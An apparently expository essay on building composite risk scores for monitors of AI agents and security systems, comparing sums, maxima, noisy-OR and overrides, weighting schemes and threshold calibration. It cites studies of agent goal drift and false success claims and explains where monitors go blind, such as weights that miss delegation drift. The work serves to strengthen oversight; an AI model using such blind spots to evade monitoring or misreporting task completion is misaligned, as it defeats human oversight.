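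The best possible result for a shift of this size is 75%, and reaching it requires weights that match the direction of the shift. The equal-weight sum reaches 75% in the second column because its weights happen to match that direction. A sum with all its weight on the shifted signal would reach 75% in the first column.

The difference between the sum and the maximum grows as signals are added. With ten signals, the sum detects a shift of 3 on one of them in 8% of cases, and the maximum detects it in 47%. When a deviation of the same length is spread over all ten, the sum still detects it in 75% of cases, and the maximum in only 15%. Adding signals to a sum as a precaution therefore makes it less likely to detect a problem that affects only one of them.

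Correlation between signals reduces the sum's advantage. If two of the three signals have a correlation of 0.7, the sum varies more during normal work, so its threshold must rise to 4.88. Its detection rate then falls from 28% to 19% for the single shift and from 75% to 56% for the even shift.

The theory of outlier ensembles, which combine several anomaly detectors, describes a similar trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Aggarwal and Sathe (2015), in *Theoretical Foundations and Algorithms for Outlier Ensembles*, argue that averaging reduces variance because the detectors' random errors partly cancel out. Taking the maximum can reduce bias, because a real outlier often gets a high score from only a few detectors, so the average understates it. But it also increases variance, since the maximum picks up the largest random error. They suggest mixing the two, for instance by taking the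 maximum within small groups of detectors and averaging the results.

### What happened when researchers compared the rules

The same dependence on shape appears in a study of failures by language-model agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how far an agent's internal activations at each step were from those in successful runs, then turned the step scores into one score per run. This pools one signal over time rather than combining different signals, but the arithmetic is the same. They chose the maximum in advance because they considered one abnormal step enough to make the whole run abnormal.

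The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing gives 0.5. On arithmetic problems solved by the model Qwen2.5-32B, the maximum reached 0.809, while the mean of the three highest step scores reached 0.853. On 150 customer-service runs, the maximum reached 0.810 and the plain mean reached 0.651. Naagarajan and Streif explain that a wrong arithmetic answer mildly disturbs several steps, while a customer-service agent that gives up usually does so in a single step. Their explanation fits the calculation above quite well, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

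They also combined three signals with an equal-weight sum: the distance of the activations, the distance of the text from that of successful runs, and whether a tool had returned an error. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the sum detected 58% of failures, against 49% for the text signal and 47% for the activations. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the text signal alone detected more than the sum, 79% against 71%. With only 21 successful runs, a 5% false-alarm rate means roughly one false alarm, so the differences could easily be noise.

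Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a much larger experiment in security monitoring, simulating the logs of a large technology company in ten runs of 36 hours each. The runs contained 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. The monitor watched people, devices and services rather than language-model agents. It kept a risk score for each one, which built up as signals arrived. Canale fed the same signals into different rules for combining them.

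| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarms per day | Attacks detected within 10 false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, counting agreement between detectors, not rules | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |

When every rule has the same false-alarm allowance, as in the last column, the maximum does better than the sum. Without that limit, the sum detected a far larger share of attacks but raised over 400 times as many false alarms, probably because the scores accumulated over hours. If we ignore the gradual decay that Canale built in, a harmless signal of 0.3 that fires four times adds 1.2 to a sum, gives 0.76 under noisy-OR and leaves a maximum at 0.3.

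The largest improvement came from discounting signals that fire often. In the rarity-weighted version, a signal with a score of $s$ counts as

$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}$$

where $f$ is the number of times per day that its rule fires. A signal of 0.8 counts as 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and as 0.07 if it fires 100 times. This raised the share of attacks detected within the allowance from 10% to 49%, a far bigger change than any switch between the sum, the maximum and plain noisy-OR. Canale reports no rarity-weighted sum, so it is unclear how much noisy-OR itself contributes once the common signals have been discounted.

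Canale also tested combinations learned from labelled attacks, training on three runs and testing on seven others. On the test runs, rarity-weighted noisy-OR detected 45% of attacks within the allowance. A likelihood ratio, which multiplies the evidence from each signal as if the signals were independent, detected 37%. A stacking model, which learns how to combine the signals, detected 59%. It did equally well when trained on only the first 16 types of attack.

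In a separate test, each simulated attack consisted of three faint anomalies spread over several signals, affecting the same person or service a few hours apart. Rarity-weighted noisy-OR detected 70% of these attacks at 30 false alarms per day. Fixed attack signatures, which check one event at a time, detected 25% and produced thousands of false alarms in the standard runs.

These results don't establish a general ranking of the methods. On a different synthetic insider-threat dataset, with a limit of ten false alarms per day, plain noisy-OR detected 46% of cases, the rarity-weighted version detected 30%, and the behavioural signals without fusion detected 53%. On 58 days of real authentication logs, rarity-weighted noisy-OR detected none of the 169 red-team cases, because there was no second source to corroborate the individual signals.

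For rules based on distance or density, the best evidence comes from intrusion detection on provenance graphs, which record how processes, files and network connections interact. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave every item in the graph three anomaly scores, for its attributes, structural role and interactions. It compared weighted sums of these scores with several other ways to combine them, including a multivariate Gaussian model, which ranks items in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

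Each score is a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, averaged over two datasets from the same data source. The weighted sum scored higher than the Gaussian model on all three sources, with 0.358, 0.282 and 0.567 against 0.160, 0.220 and 0.384. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal cases, was marginally ahead of the sum on only the second source, with 0.284.

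Yang and colleagues attribute the sum's success to monotonicity, meaning that a higher signal never lowers the score. In their example, an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, could rate an item with scores of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.11 as more anomalous than one with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. It could do so because the first combination is rarer, even though the second is obviously more suspicious. This seems a strong argument for making a risk score monotonic. The Mahalanobis example above has the same problem as the isolation forest.

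The size of the sum's lead is less convincing, because Yang and colleagues tried 7,999 sets of weights and reported the best result on each dataset. They also searched over the other methods' settings and kept the best results, but trying so many sets of weights is bound to overstate how well the sum performs. The best weights also differed between datasets, and developers can't choose a real monitor's weights after seeing the attacks.

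Their own system avoids choosing a single set. It runs seven detectors and flags an item when at least four agree. Three detectors use one score each, two use the two highest scores, and two use all three. Without dataset-specific weights, this system scored 0.370, 0.254 and 0.599, about the same as the best sums. Voting this way covers several patterns of deviation, but a single extreme score can lead to a flag only if it also pushes the combined scores over their thresholds.

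### Hard overrides beside a sum

Another way to limit compensation is to keep the sum and add a rule that overrides it when one signal is bad enough. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) does this when scoring recorded agent runs after they finish. It takes a weighted sum of ten component scores, each from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with weights from 0.06 to 0.15. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would have a weighted sum of 92.

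To prevent this, the framework caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness (whether the answer matches what the tools returned) or execution integrity (whether the run followed the expected pattern) scores 29.9 or below. A geometric mean would lower the total much less. With a security score of 29.9 and full marks elsewhere, the weighted sum is 94, the geometric mean is 91 and the capped score is 30.

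The cap may make a large difference to the published results. In tests of five models on nine tasks each, 5 of the 45 totals are exactly 30. Two of them belong to GPT-5, whose average is 80.6, compared with 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Without the cap, those two totals could have been as high as about 96, which would have raised GPT-5's average to about 95. Nag and colleagues don't give the uncapped totals, so the cap could account for the whole gap between the two models or much less of it.

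The cap also makes the total jump at the threshold. A component score of 30 instead of 29.9 can change the total by more than 60 points, and these scores come partly from a language-model judge on a single run per task. The choice of which components can cap the total is also debatable. Nag and colleagues give execution integrity the lowest weight because they consider it a sign of quality more than of outright failure, yet it is one of the three that can cap the total. Instruction integrity, which checks whether an attacker has altered the user's request, cannot cap the total even though it shares the highest weight.

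Live monitors can use overrides in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each user prompt with short example sentences, called anchors, describing good and bad behaviour. It takes the three most similar anchors of each kind and calculates a weighted mean of their similarities:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{top}_3} w_a \cos(q, a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{top}_3} w_a}$$

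where $q$ is the prompt, $a$ an anchor, $w_a$ its weight and $\cos$ the cosine similarity of their numerical representations. The drift score is the result for good anchors minus the result for bad ones. A value below −0.032 raises an alert.

Wang compares each prompt with the three most similar anchors. Wang rejects the average anchor because averaging 25 different sentences produces something generic, and the maximum because one accidental match would be enough for an alert. On 100 test prompts, replacing the average anchor with the top three raised the AUROC only from 0.7928 to 0.7935, while rewriting the anchors to sound like real prompts had raised it from 0.51 to 0.79. Using the top three also shows which anchors caused an alert. The monitor still uses the maximum as an override with a stricter limit, raising an alert when any single bad anchor has a similarity of 0.538 or more. Wang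 doesn't report how many true or false alerts this override produces.

An override is only as reliable as the signal behind it, as Canale shows with a malware classifier. The simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, so rarity weighting gave very little weight to the appearance of a new program, and fusion without the classifier detected only 5% of attacks that used one. Letting the classifier raise alerts directly increased detection to 95% and added about two false alarms per day. But when the harmless programs came from development tools that the classifier had never seen, false alarms rose from 41 to 99 per day, and with 3,000 new programs a day they reached 582. Feeding the classifier's score into the fusion instead kept false alarms at 45 and 47 per day in these two cases, but detection fell to 61% and 49%.

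Some monitors raise an alert if any signal crosses its own threshold, instead of adding the signals together. This amounts to taking the maximum of the signals, with each measured relative to its threshold. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for robots, with one signal for whether the current scene looks like a failure and another for whether the next planned action would lead to one. On a measure that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms, the rule scored higher than either signal alone in all four simulated settings (for example, 0.701 against 0.671 and 0.683). In one setting, however, its accuracy, averaged over successful and failed runs, was slightly lower than that of either signal (0.785 against 0.795 and 0.792).

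False alarms add up under any rule of this kind. If two independent signals each have a 5% false-alarm rate, alerting on either gives a combined rate of 9.75%. The builder therefore has to divide the false-alarm allowance between the sum and the override. In the three-signal calculation, if the sum and the maximum each get a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate stays within 1%. Alerting on either then detects about 56% of cases in which a single signal shifts by 3, and about 68% of those in which all three shift by 1.73. In each case, that is 6 or 7 percentage points below the better of the two rules used alone and roughly 27 above the worse one.

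## Choosing the weights

An override limits the damage from poor weights, but the sum beside it still needs weights. Builders usually make them all equal, ask experts, derive them from the correlations between signals, or fit them to labelled cases. These methods can produce very different weights. The OECD applied several methods to the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators. Technology exports had a weight of 0.06 under factor analysis, which uses correlations, and 0.21 when experts compared the indicators in pairs. South Korea ranked fifth of 23 countries with the factor analysis weights and second with the experts' weights.

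### Equal weights and expert judgement

Equal weights treat a one-unit rise as equally worrying on every signal, which is only plausible if the units are comparable. Their effect also depends on how the builder divides up the signals. If a monitor has three signals for tool use (which tools an agent uses, in what order and how often) and one for delegation, equal weights give tool use three quarters of the total weight. The usual remedy is to reduce the weights of correlated signals, but the OECD warns against doing this automatically. In an index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, yet they arguably measure different things.

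The simplest way to use expert judgement is budget allocation. Each expert divides 100 points among the signals, and each signal's average becomes its weight. The OECD recommends this method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people become inconsistent with more. It also notes that experts may give points for urgency instead of importance, so a team that has just dealt with a delegation incident will probably give delegation too many. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the experts give tool use 70 points and half give it 10, the average is 40, which none of them chose.

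Pairwise comparison asks which of two signals matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose an expert rates tool use as 2 times as important as action risk and 3 times as important as delegation depth, and rates risk as 2 times as important as depth. The standard calculation takes the main eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three signals, this is the same as multiplying the three ratios in each row, taking the cube root and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

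$$(1 \times 2 \times 3)^{1/3} = 1.82, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 2\right)^{1/3} = 1, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1\right)^{1/3} = 0.55$$

The weights are therefore 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The expert's answers aren't quite consistent, since 2 times 2 is 4, not 3, but the inconsistency ratio is only about 0.01, well below the usual limit of 0.1. This consistency check is the main advantage over budget allocation. The drawback is the number of questions, which rises from 3 for three signals to 66 for twelve.

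In both methods, people judge importance, but the weights in a weighted sum represent trade-offs, such as how large a rise in delegation depth is as worrying as a given rise in tool use. People find it hard to state these trade-offs directly. In conjoint analysis, which the OECD describes as a way to infer them, people rank whole scenarios and analysts calculate the weights from the rankings. For a monitor, reviewers could compare pairs of past sessions and say which one they would investigate first. This still assumes that the reviewers know what a dangerous session looks like, and they may not if it involves a kind of drift they have never seen.

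### The default weights in CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) set the weights in *CORTEX* by judgement. CORTEX scores types of AI vulnerability instead of monitoring a running agent, but it also ends with a weighted sum. Its 29 vulnerability groups come from more than 1,200 reported incidents. Severity, which combines likelihood and impact, has a weight of 0.35. The sensitivity of the setting, the level of governance and the risk remaining after safeguards have 0.15 each, and technical exposure and deployment exposure have 0.10 each. Muhammad and colleagues want severity to dominate, while giving governance and remaining risk enough weight to reflect regulatory scrutiny and failed controls. This explains the order of the weights, but not why severity should have 0.35 rather than 0.25 or 0.45.

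Their main scorecard makes it easy to test the choice, because it gives every group the same values on the other five components. Those five add 0.4375 to every score, so

$$\text{score} = 0.4375 + 0.35 \times \text{severity}$$

Severity accounts for all the variation between groups despite its weight of 0.35, and no set of positive weights would change their order. But the weights do affect the risk tiers. With the default weights, 14 groups reach 0.70, the bottom of the "High" tier. With six equal weights, seven of these drop to "Moderate", and two groups in the "Low" tier rise to "Moderate". Six of the 14 score only 0.705. Lowering the weight on severity to 0.29 and raising the others in proportion is enough to move all six to "Moderate".

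Muhammad and colleagues also simulated uncertainty in the scores, but they varied the components and kept the weights fixed. For prompt injection, in which hidden instructions manipulate a model, they report a score with a standard deviation of 0.012. Switching to equal weights lowers that score by 0.046, almost four times the standard deviation. They leave other sets of weights to future work.

### Principal components

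Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most across the data, for weights of a fixed overall size. It is attractive because nobody has to judge how important each indicator is. The OECD points out that the resulting weights only correct for overlap between indicators, and that the method can't produce weights if the indicators don't correlate. The weights also depend on how the factors are extracted. In the Technology Achievement Index, two extraction methods gave the university indicator weights of 0.16 and 0.02.

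A more serious problem for a monitor is that the analysis favours the directions in which normal behaviour varies most. Suppose Fernandez's three signals have equal variances, tool use and action risk have a correlation of 0.7, and delegation depth is independent of both. The first principal component gives equal weights to tool use and action risk and a weight of zero to delegation depth. If a monitor used this component as its score, delegation depth could never trigger an alert. Principal components can still help a builder see which signals overlap, but they are a poor source of weights for detecting departures from normal behaviour.

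### The best weights for a known deviation

If the builder knows what a deviation looks like, there is an exact answer. Let $d$ be the list of changes in each signal's mean when the deviation occurs, and $C$ the covariance matrix of the signals during normal work. The deviation raises the average score by $w \cdot d$, and the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{w^\top C w}$. Their ratio measures how far the deviation moves the score relative to its normal variation:

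$$\text{separation} = \frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{w^\top C w}}$$

If the signals follow a normal distribution and the deviation leaves $C$ unchanged, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is $\Phi(\text{separation} - 2.33)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The detection rate is therefore 50% at a separation of 2.33 and 75% at a separation of 3.

To find the best weights, define $u = C^{1/2} w$ and $v = C^{-1/2} d$. Then $w \cdot d = u \cdot v$ and $w^\top C w = u \cdot u$, so

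$$\text{separation} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|} = |v| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$. The builder can't change $|v|$, so the separation is largest when the angle is zero and $u$ is proportional to $v$. Substituting back gives

$$w \propto C^{-1} d$$

The largest possible separation is $\sqrt{d^\top C^{-1} d}$, the Mahalanobis distance of the deviation. If the signals are independent, each weight is the signal's shift divided by its variance.

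In Fernandez's tool drift scenario, tool use rises by 0.0932, action risk rises by 0.0985 and delegation depth doesn't change. Suppose tool use and action risk have standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.036 during normal operation. If the two are independent, the best weights for the three measures are 0.58, 0.42 and 0. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, the best weights are 0.72, 0.28 and 0, because action risk adds less new information. Above a correlation of about 0.88, the weight on action risk becomes negative. A builder who estimates the correlation from a few dozen sessions could easily get the sign of that weight wrong.

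### Weights tuned to one deviation lose others

The zero weights on delegation depth would prevent the monitor from detecting delegation drift, the kind that Fernandez's original weights detect fastest. This is a general problem. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for three independent signals, each with a standard deviation of 1, when one signal shifts by 3.

| Weights on tool use, risk and depth | Tool use shifts | Risk shifts | Depth shifts | Average |
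|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 39% | 30% | 15% | 28% |
| Equal | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 73% | 3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 75% | 1% | 1% | 26% |

The first row follows from the formula. The standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.587$. When tool use shifts by 3, the score rises by 1.20, so the separation is 2.04 and the detection rate is 39%. When depth shifts by the same amount, the score rises by only 0.75, so the separation is 1.28 and the detection rate is 15%.

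The squares of the three separations add up to 9 whatever the weights, so increasing one separation reduces at least one of the others. If the three deviations are equally likely, the average detection rate barely changes from row to row. The weights mostly affect which deviations the monitor misses. Equal weights give the highest worst-case rate, 28%, which is a good reason to use them when the builder has no idea which signal will move. They still give the highest worst-case rate when the signals are positively correlated, as long as each deviation shifts only one signal and all the shifts are the same standardised size.

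Correlation can make tuning even riskier. Suppose a monitor combines only two signals, tool use and action risk, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. If the builder expects tool use to shift by 3 while action risk stays the same, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.7. They detect 97% of such cases, compared with 24% for equal weights. But if both signals shift by 3, which is surely more alarming, the tuned weights detect only 14% of cases, while equal weights detect 82%.

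### The argument that weights hardly matter

Some statisticians and psychologists have long argued that choosing weights is mostly wasted effort. Samuel Wilks showed in *Weighting Systems for Linear Functions of Correlated Variables When There Is No Dependent Variable* (1938) that as the number of positively correlated variables grows, the sums produced by two different sets of positive weights become almost perfectly correlated.

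The choice of weights matters less when the signals are more correlated. For example, one score could give three signals with equal variances weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another could use the same weights in reverse order. The two scores have a correlation of 0.33 if the signals are independent, 0.87 if every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.7, and 0.96 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. With less extreme weights, the two scores would be even more similar.

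Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that replacing fitted regression weights with equal ones usually loses little predictive accuracy, provided the predictors are standardised and scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), collected practical examples such as predicting the grades of graduate students. Equal weights often predicted better than the experts, and sometimes better than regression weights fitted to one sample and applied to another. Equal weights can outperform fitted ones because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample they come from.

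The argument depends on several conditions. Higher values of every signal have to indicate higher risk, and the signals need comparable scales. They should be positively correlated, and having many of them helps. The outcome should also depend on most of the signals to a similar degree. Finally, the usual measures of success, such as the correlation between two scores or between a prediction and an outcome, average over all cases, not just the extreme ones.

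### Whether a monitor of rare deviations meets the conditions

A monitor can meet the first two conditions with sensible scaling, although some signals are ambiguous, since a fall in action risk can also be a bad sign. The condition on correlation is harder to meet. Tool use and action risk probably rise and fall together, but delegation depth moves separately from them in Fernandez's simulations. Positive correlation in normal traffic also doesn't help much if the deviation breaks it.

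The assumption that the outcome depends on most signals fails in the same way. When only delegation changes, the best weights for independent signals are 0, 0 and 1, which are about as far from equal as weights can be. Most monitors also have few signals at the top level, three in Fernandez's case, so there are few others to offset a poorly weighted one.

Averaging over all cases is perhaps the most misleading part, because it can hide large differences in what two sets of weights detect. Equal weights detect a shift in depth in 28% of cases and Fernandez's weights in 15%, although the two scores have a correlation of 0.983 when the signals are independent and have equal variance. The false alarms also differ. When each score has a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 80% of the normal cases that trigger one also trigger the other.

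So the equal-weights argument applies fairly well to monitors that rank ordinary sessions or look for broad changes affecting most signals, but poorly to alerts about rare deviations in one or two signals. Even for those alerts, it gives a reason to distrust elaborate fitting, because rare deviations provide very little data to fit.

### Weights learned from labelled cases

Fitting weights to labelled cases is a way to estimate $C^{-1}d$ from data. Logistic regression, the most common method, estimates weights in exactly this direction if normal and deviating cases both follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Learned combinations can work well, as the stacking model did on Canale's simulated attacks, but they rely on future deviations resembling the labelled ones.

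That assumption is often a bigger problem than the number of cases. Suppose $C$ is known and there are three independent signals, each with a standard deviation of 1. Six examples of the same shift of 3 in one signal are then enough to find weights with an average separation of about 2.9, close to the maximum of 3. But if all the examples are tool drift, even 600 of them would not make the weights better at detecting delegation drift.

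The Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* measures how far a language model's answers move as the model repeatedly revises them. Its learned weights are 0.38 for changes in meaning, 0.29 for changes in the overall distribution of outputs, 0.21 for changes in structure and 0.12 for changes in vocabulary. The alert threshold is 0.44. *SAHOO* describes the fitting inconsistently. One section reports 6 calibration tasks and another reports 18. With three rounds of revision per task, that means either 18 or 54 observations, and rounds from the same task are unlikely to be independent. The main text describes logistic regression, while the appendix describes choosing the weights that maximise the AUROC, which can give different weights.

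Even 54 observations would leave a lot of uncertainty. The paper doesn't give the number that experts labelled as drift, but if it was ten, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Many quite different sets of weights would then be impossible to tell apart. The paper also treats the weight of 0.38 as evidence that changes in meaning are the main cause of drift, but a nominal weight doesn't measure influence. It doesn't compare the published index with an equal-weight version. If the four signals had equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.5, the two versions would have a correlation of 0.986, so fitting the weights may have made little difference on ordinary cases.

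A larger experiment better shows how much learned weights depend on the setting. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) combined two detectors that learn what healthy agent runs look like. One predicts each step from the previous ones and accumulates its errors, so it needs time to build up evidence. The other uses a Mahalanobis distance and does not accumulate errors. Dubey fit the weights with a logistic regression on runs with injected failures. The Mahalanobis detector's share of the weight was 0.38 where failures had many steps to develop and 0.99 where they had few.

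The combination had an average AUROC of 0.826 over eight datasets, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the two detectors alone. But on seven of the eight, it did no better than whichever detector was stronger on that dataset, and its detection rate was 14 percentage points lower on average. Dubey therefore recommends the combination only when the builder doesn't know which setting to expect. That recommendation seems right, and the benefit is weaker than the average AUROC suggests.

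The same paper has an example of equal weights failing. On 604 agent runs from an outside benchmark with safety labels, the first detector had an AUROC of 0.779 and the second had 0.457, slightly worse than guessing. Every equal blend scored between 0.438 and 0.463, about as bad as the second detector, probably because that detector's scores varied much more and dominated the sum.

Dubey also added a third set of measurements, which checked the content of tool results. When the logistic regression weighted these along with the rest, detection of corrupted content rose from 21% to 32%, but detection of behavioural failures fell from 71% to 69%. Giving the content measurements their own alert rule raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% and detection of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. A separate rule can only add alerts, so some improvement was inevitable, and Dubey doesn't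 give the false-alarm rates next to these figures. Still, the result fits the earlier argument for using an override alongside the sum when a signal detects something the others can't.

A fixed blend sometimes performs better than its parts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show that it hasn't. A simple text classifier detected false success on customer-service tasks with an AUROC of 0.834. A 75/25 blend of this classifier and a language-model judge, presumably weighted toward the classifier, reached 0.855.

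The formula for the best weights gives some reason for caution about that gain. The strongest judge had an AUROC of only 0.640, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.41. If the scores followed normal distributions, the separations would be about 1.37 and 0.51, and the best weight on the judge would be close to zero. The scores may well be far from normal, since a judge that gives a verdict and a confidence level tends to produce clustered scores. But the comparison used only about 200 cases, and Advani doesn't explain how the 75/25 split was chosen. If that split was the best of several tried on the same cases, 0.855 is too optimistic.

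Advani also measured how many labelled cases a classifier needs in a new domain. A logistic regression trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.693. Adding 10 examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.736, and 100 raised it to 0.827. A more flexible model based on decision trees got worse, falling from 0.657 to 0.538 with 100 examples of each class. These classifiers weight thousands of words and phrases, so a score with three signals should need far fewer labelled cases. The results still support using a simple model when labels are scarce.

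### Setting weights without many labels

Most teams will have at most a few incidents, so a reasonable approach is to standardise the signals, start with equal weights, and list the deviations that the monitor has to detect. The builder can then estimate $d$ for each deviation, from a simulation if necessary, and calculate its separation.

Suppose tool drift raises standardised tool use by 3.1 and risk by 2.7, delegation drift raises depth by 3, and tool use and risk again have a correlation of 0.7. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a score with equal weights detects 67% of tool drift but only 19% of delegation drift. Doubling the weight on depth changes these rates to 42% and 45%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful and how common each kind of drift is. Experts are better placed to judge this than to judge importance in the abstract. Any labelled incidents are probably more useful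 for checking these estimates than for fitting the weights.

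## Setting the alert threshold for a given set of weights

The detection rates in the previous two sections assume a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. That threshold depends on both the weights and how the composite score varies during normal work, so the builder has to measure that variation.

### Reading the threshold from normal scores

The builder first decides how many false alarms are acceptable. If an organisation runs 1,000 normal sessions a day and its reviewers have time for ten false alarms, the false-alarm rate can be at most 1%. The builder then runs the finished score on normal sessions that played no part in fixing the baseline or the scaling constants, and sorts the results. With $n$ normal scores and a target rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th highest score, where

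$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth highest score. The 999 scores leave 1,000 gaps, counting the two open ends. A new normal score is equally likely to fall into any of them, and ten of them lie above the threshold.

If a session has 20 independent windows and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 18% of normal sessions will produce a false alarm. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score in each session avoids this by controlling the false-alarm rate per session rather than per window.

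The 1% is also only an average over the calibration samples that the builder might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that the rate for one particular sample follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 999 scores, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 scores and a target of 10%, it exceeds 15% about one time in 20. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of normal cases needed to estimate a false-alarm rate of $p$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value:

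$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Estimating a rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 normal cases, and a rate of 0.1% takes 64,000. Setting a threshold for a 1% target takes at least 99 scores, because $k$ is zero with fewer. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five real calibration runs, too few even for a 10% target, so its alarm targeted 50%. Fernandez's 50 baseline steps fill only one 50-step window.

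All these figures assume independent scores, but consecutive scores from one agent are rarely independent. Fernandez's moving average gives neighbouring scores a correlation of about 0.85 even if the underlying sums are independent. A thousand such scores estimate the average only about as precisely as 81 independent ones.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, had this problem with a monitor for agents that plan engine maintenance. Each window shares 29 of its 30 operating cycles with the next. The monitor also compares each prediction with earlier ones that it accepted, so one false alarm can lead to others. A threshold set to flag 5% of windows flagged 14% of normal windows on one dataset. They then treated each engine's whole history as one calibration case and ran the complete monitor on it. They widened the thresholds until the average share of false alarms,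 with a small-sample correction, was at most 5%. Across all the test data, the monitor then flagged 2.7% of normal windows. This method needs at least 19 engine histories for a 5% target, however many windows each one contains.

### Changing the weights but not the threshold

Suppose someone gives the three signals in Fernandez's monitor equal weights and leaves the threshold at 0.20. The score after tool drift is then (0.2432 + 0.3465 + 0)/3 = 0.197 instead of 0.219, so the monitor no longer raises an alert. A reviewer could easily conclude that the alert depended on the weights.

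But the normal score has also fallen, from 0.147 to 0.133, because equal weights count delegation depth more heavily, and it is near zero in both cases. The threshold is now 0.067 above the normal score, up from 0.053. Restoring the original distance would lower the threshold to 0.186, and the alert would return.

Keeping the same distance is only a rough correction, because the new weights also change how much the normal score varies. As before, suppose tool use and action risk have standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.036 and a correlation of 0.7. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.0227 with the original weights and 0.0203 with equal ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rates are:

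| Weights | Threshold | Alert at the drifted score? | False-alarm rate | Detection rate for tool drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.200 | Yes | 1% | 79% |
| Equal | 0.200, unchanged | No | 0.05% | 43% |
| Equal | 0.186, same distance above normal | Yes | 0.4% | 70% |
| Equal | 0.180, same false-alarm rate | Yes | 1% | 79% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the two sets of weights detect tool drift equally well. Nearly all of the drop from 79% to 43% comes from accidentally making the threshold stricter.

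Keeping the threshold fixed can also hide a real effect of changing the weights. Switching to equal weights raises the weight on delegation depth from 0.25 to 0.33, which should make delegation drift easier to detect. With the other two signals at their normal values, the original monitor raises an alert when the depth deviation reaches 0.21. The equal-weight monitor raises one at 0.14 if the builder resets the threshold to 0.180, but only at 0.20 if the threshold is unchanged.

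Testing new weights at a fixed threshold mixes a change in what the score responds to with a change in how strict the threshold is. This is fine if the test is meant to show how live alerts would change if somebody edited the weights and forgot to recalibrate the threshold, or if a contract or policy requires a threshold of 0.20.

To choose between sets of weights, or to check whether an alert depends on an arbitrary choice among them, the builder should reset the threshold to the same false-alarm rate for each set. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compares two drift detectors this way, allowing each a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In simulated drift that began among harmless actions, a detector that tracked the whole mix of actions gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation became visible, compared with 12 for a detector that counted only prohibited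 actions. If their false-alarm rates had differed, a looser threshold could have explained the earlier warning.

### Other changes that require a new threshold

Changes to the scaling or the aggregation rule also require a new threshold, as do some changes outside the formula. Fernandez reports a smoothed normal score of 0.154 in the simulation and 0.095 in the n8n test, so a threshold of 0.20 would be more than twice as far above the normal score in the n8n test. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) studies monitors whose smoothing runs on clock time instead of agent steps, and reports that the same monitor either alarmed almost constantly or never fired, depending on how long the agent took between steps.

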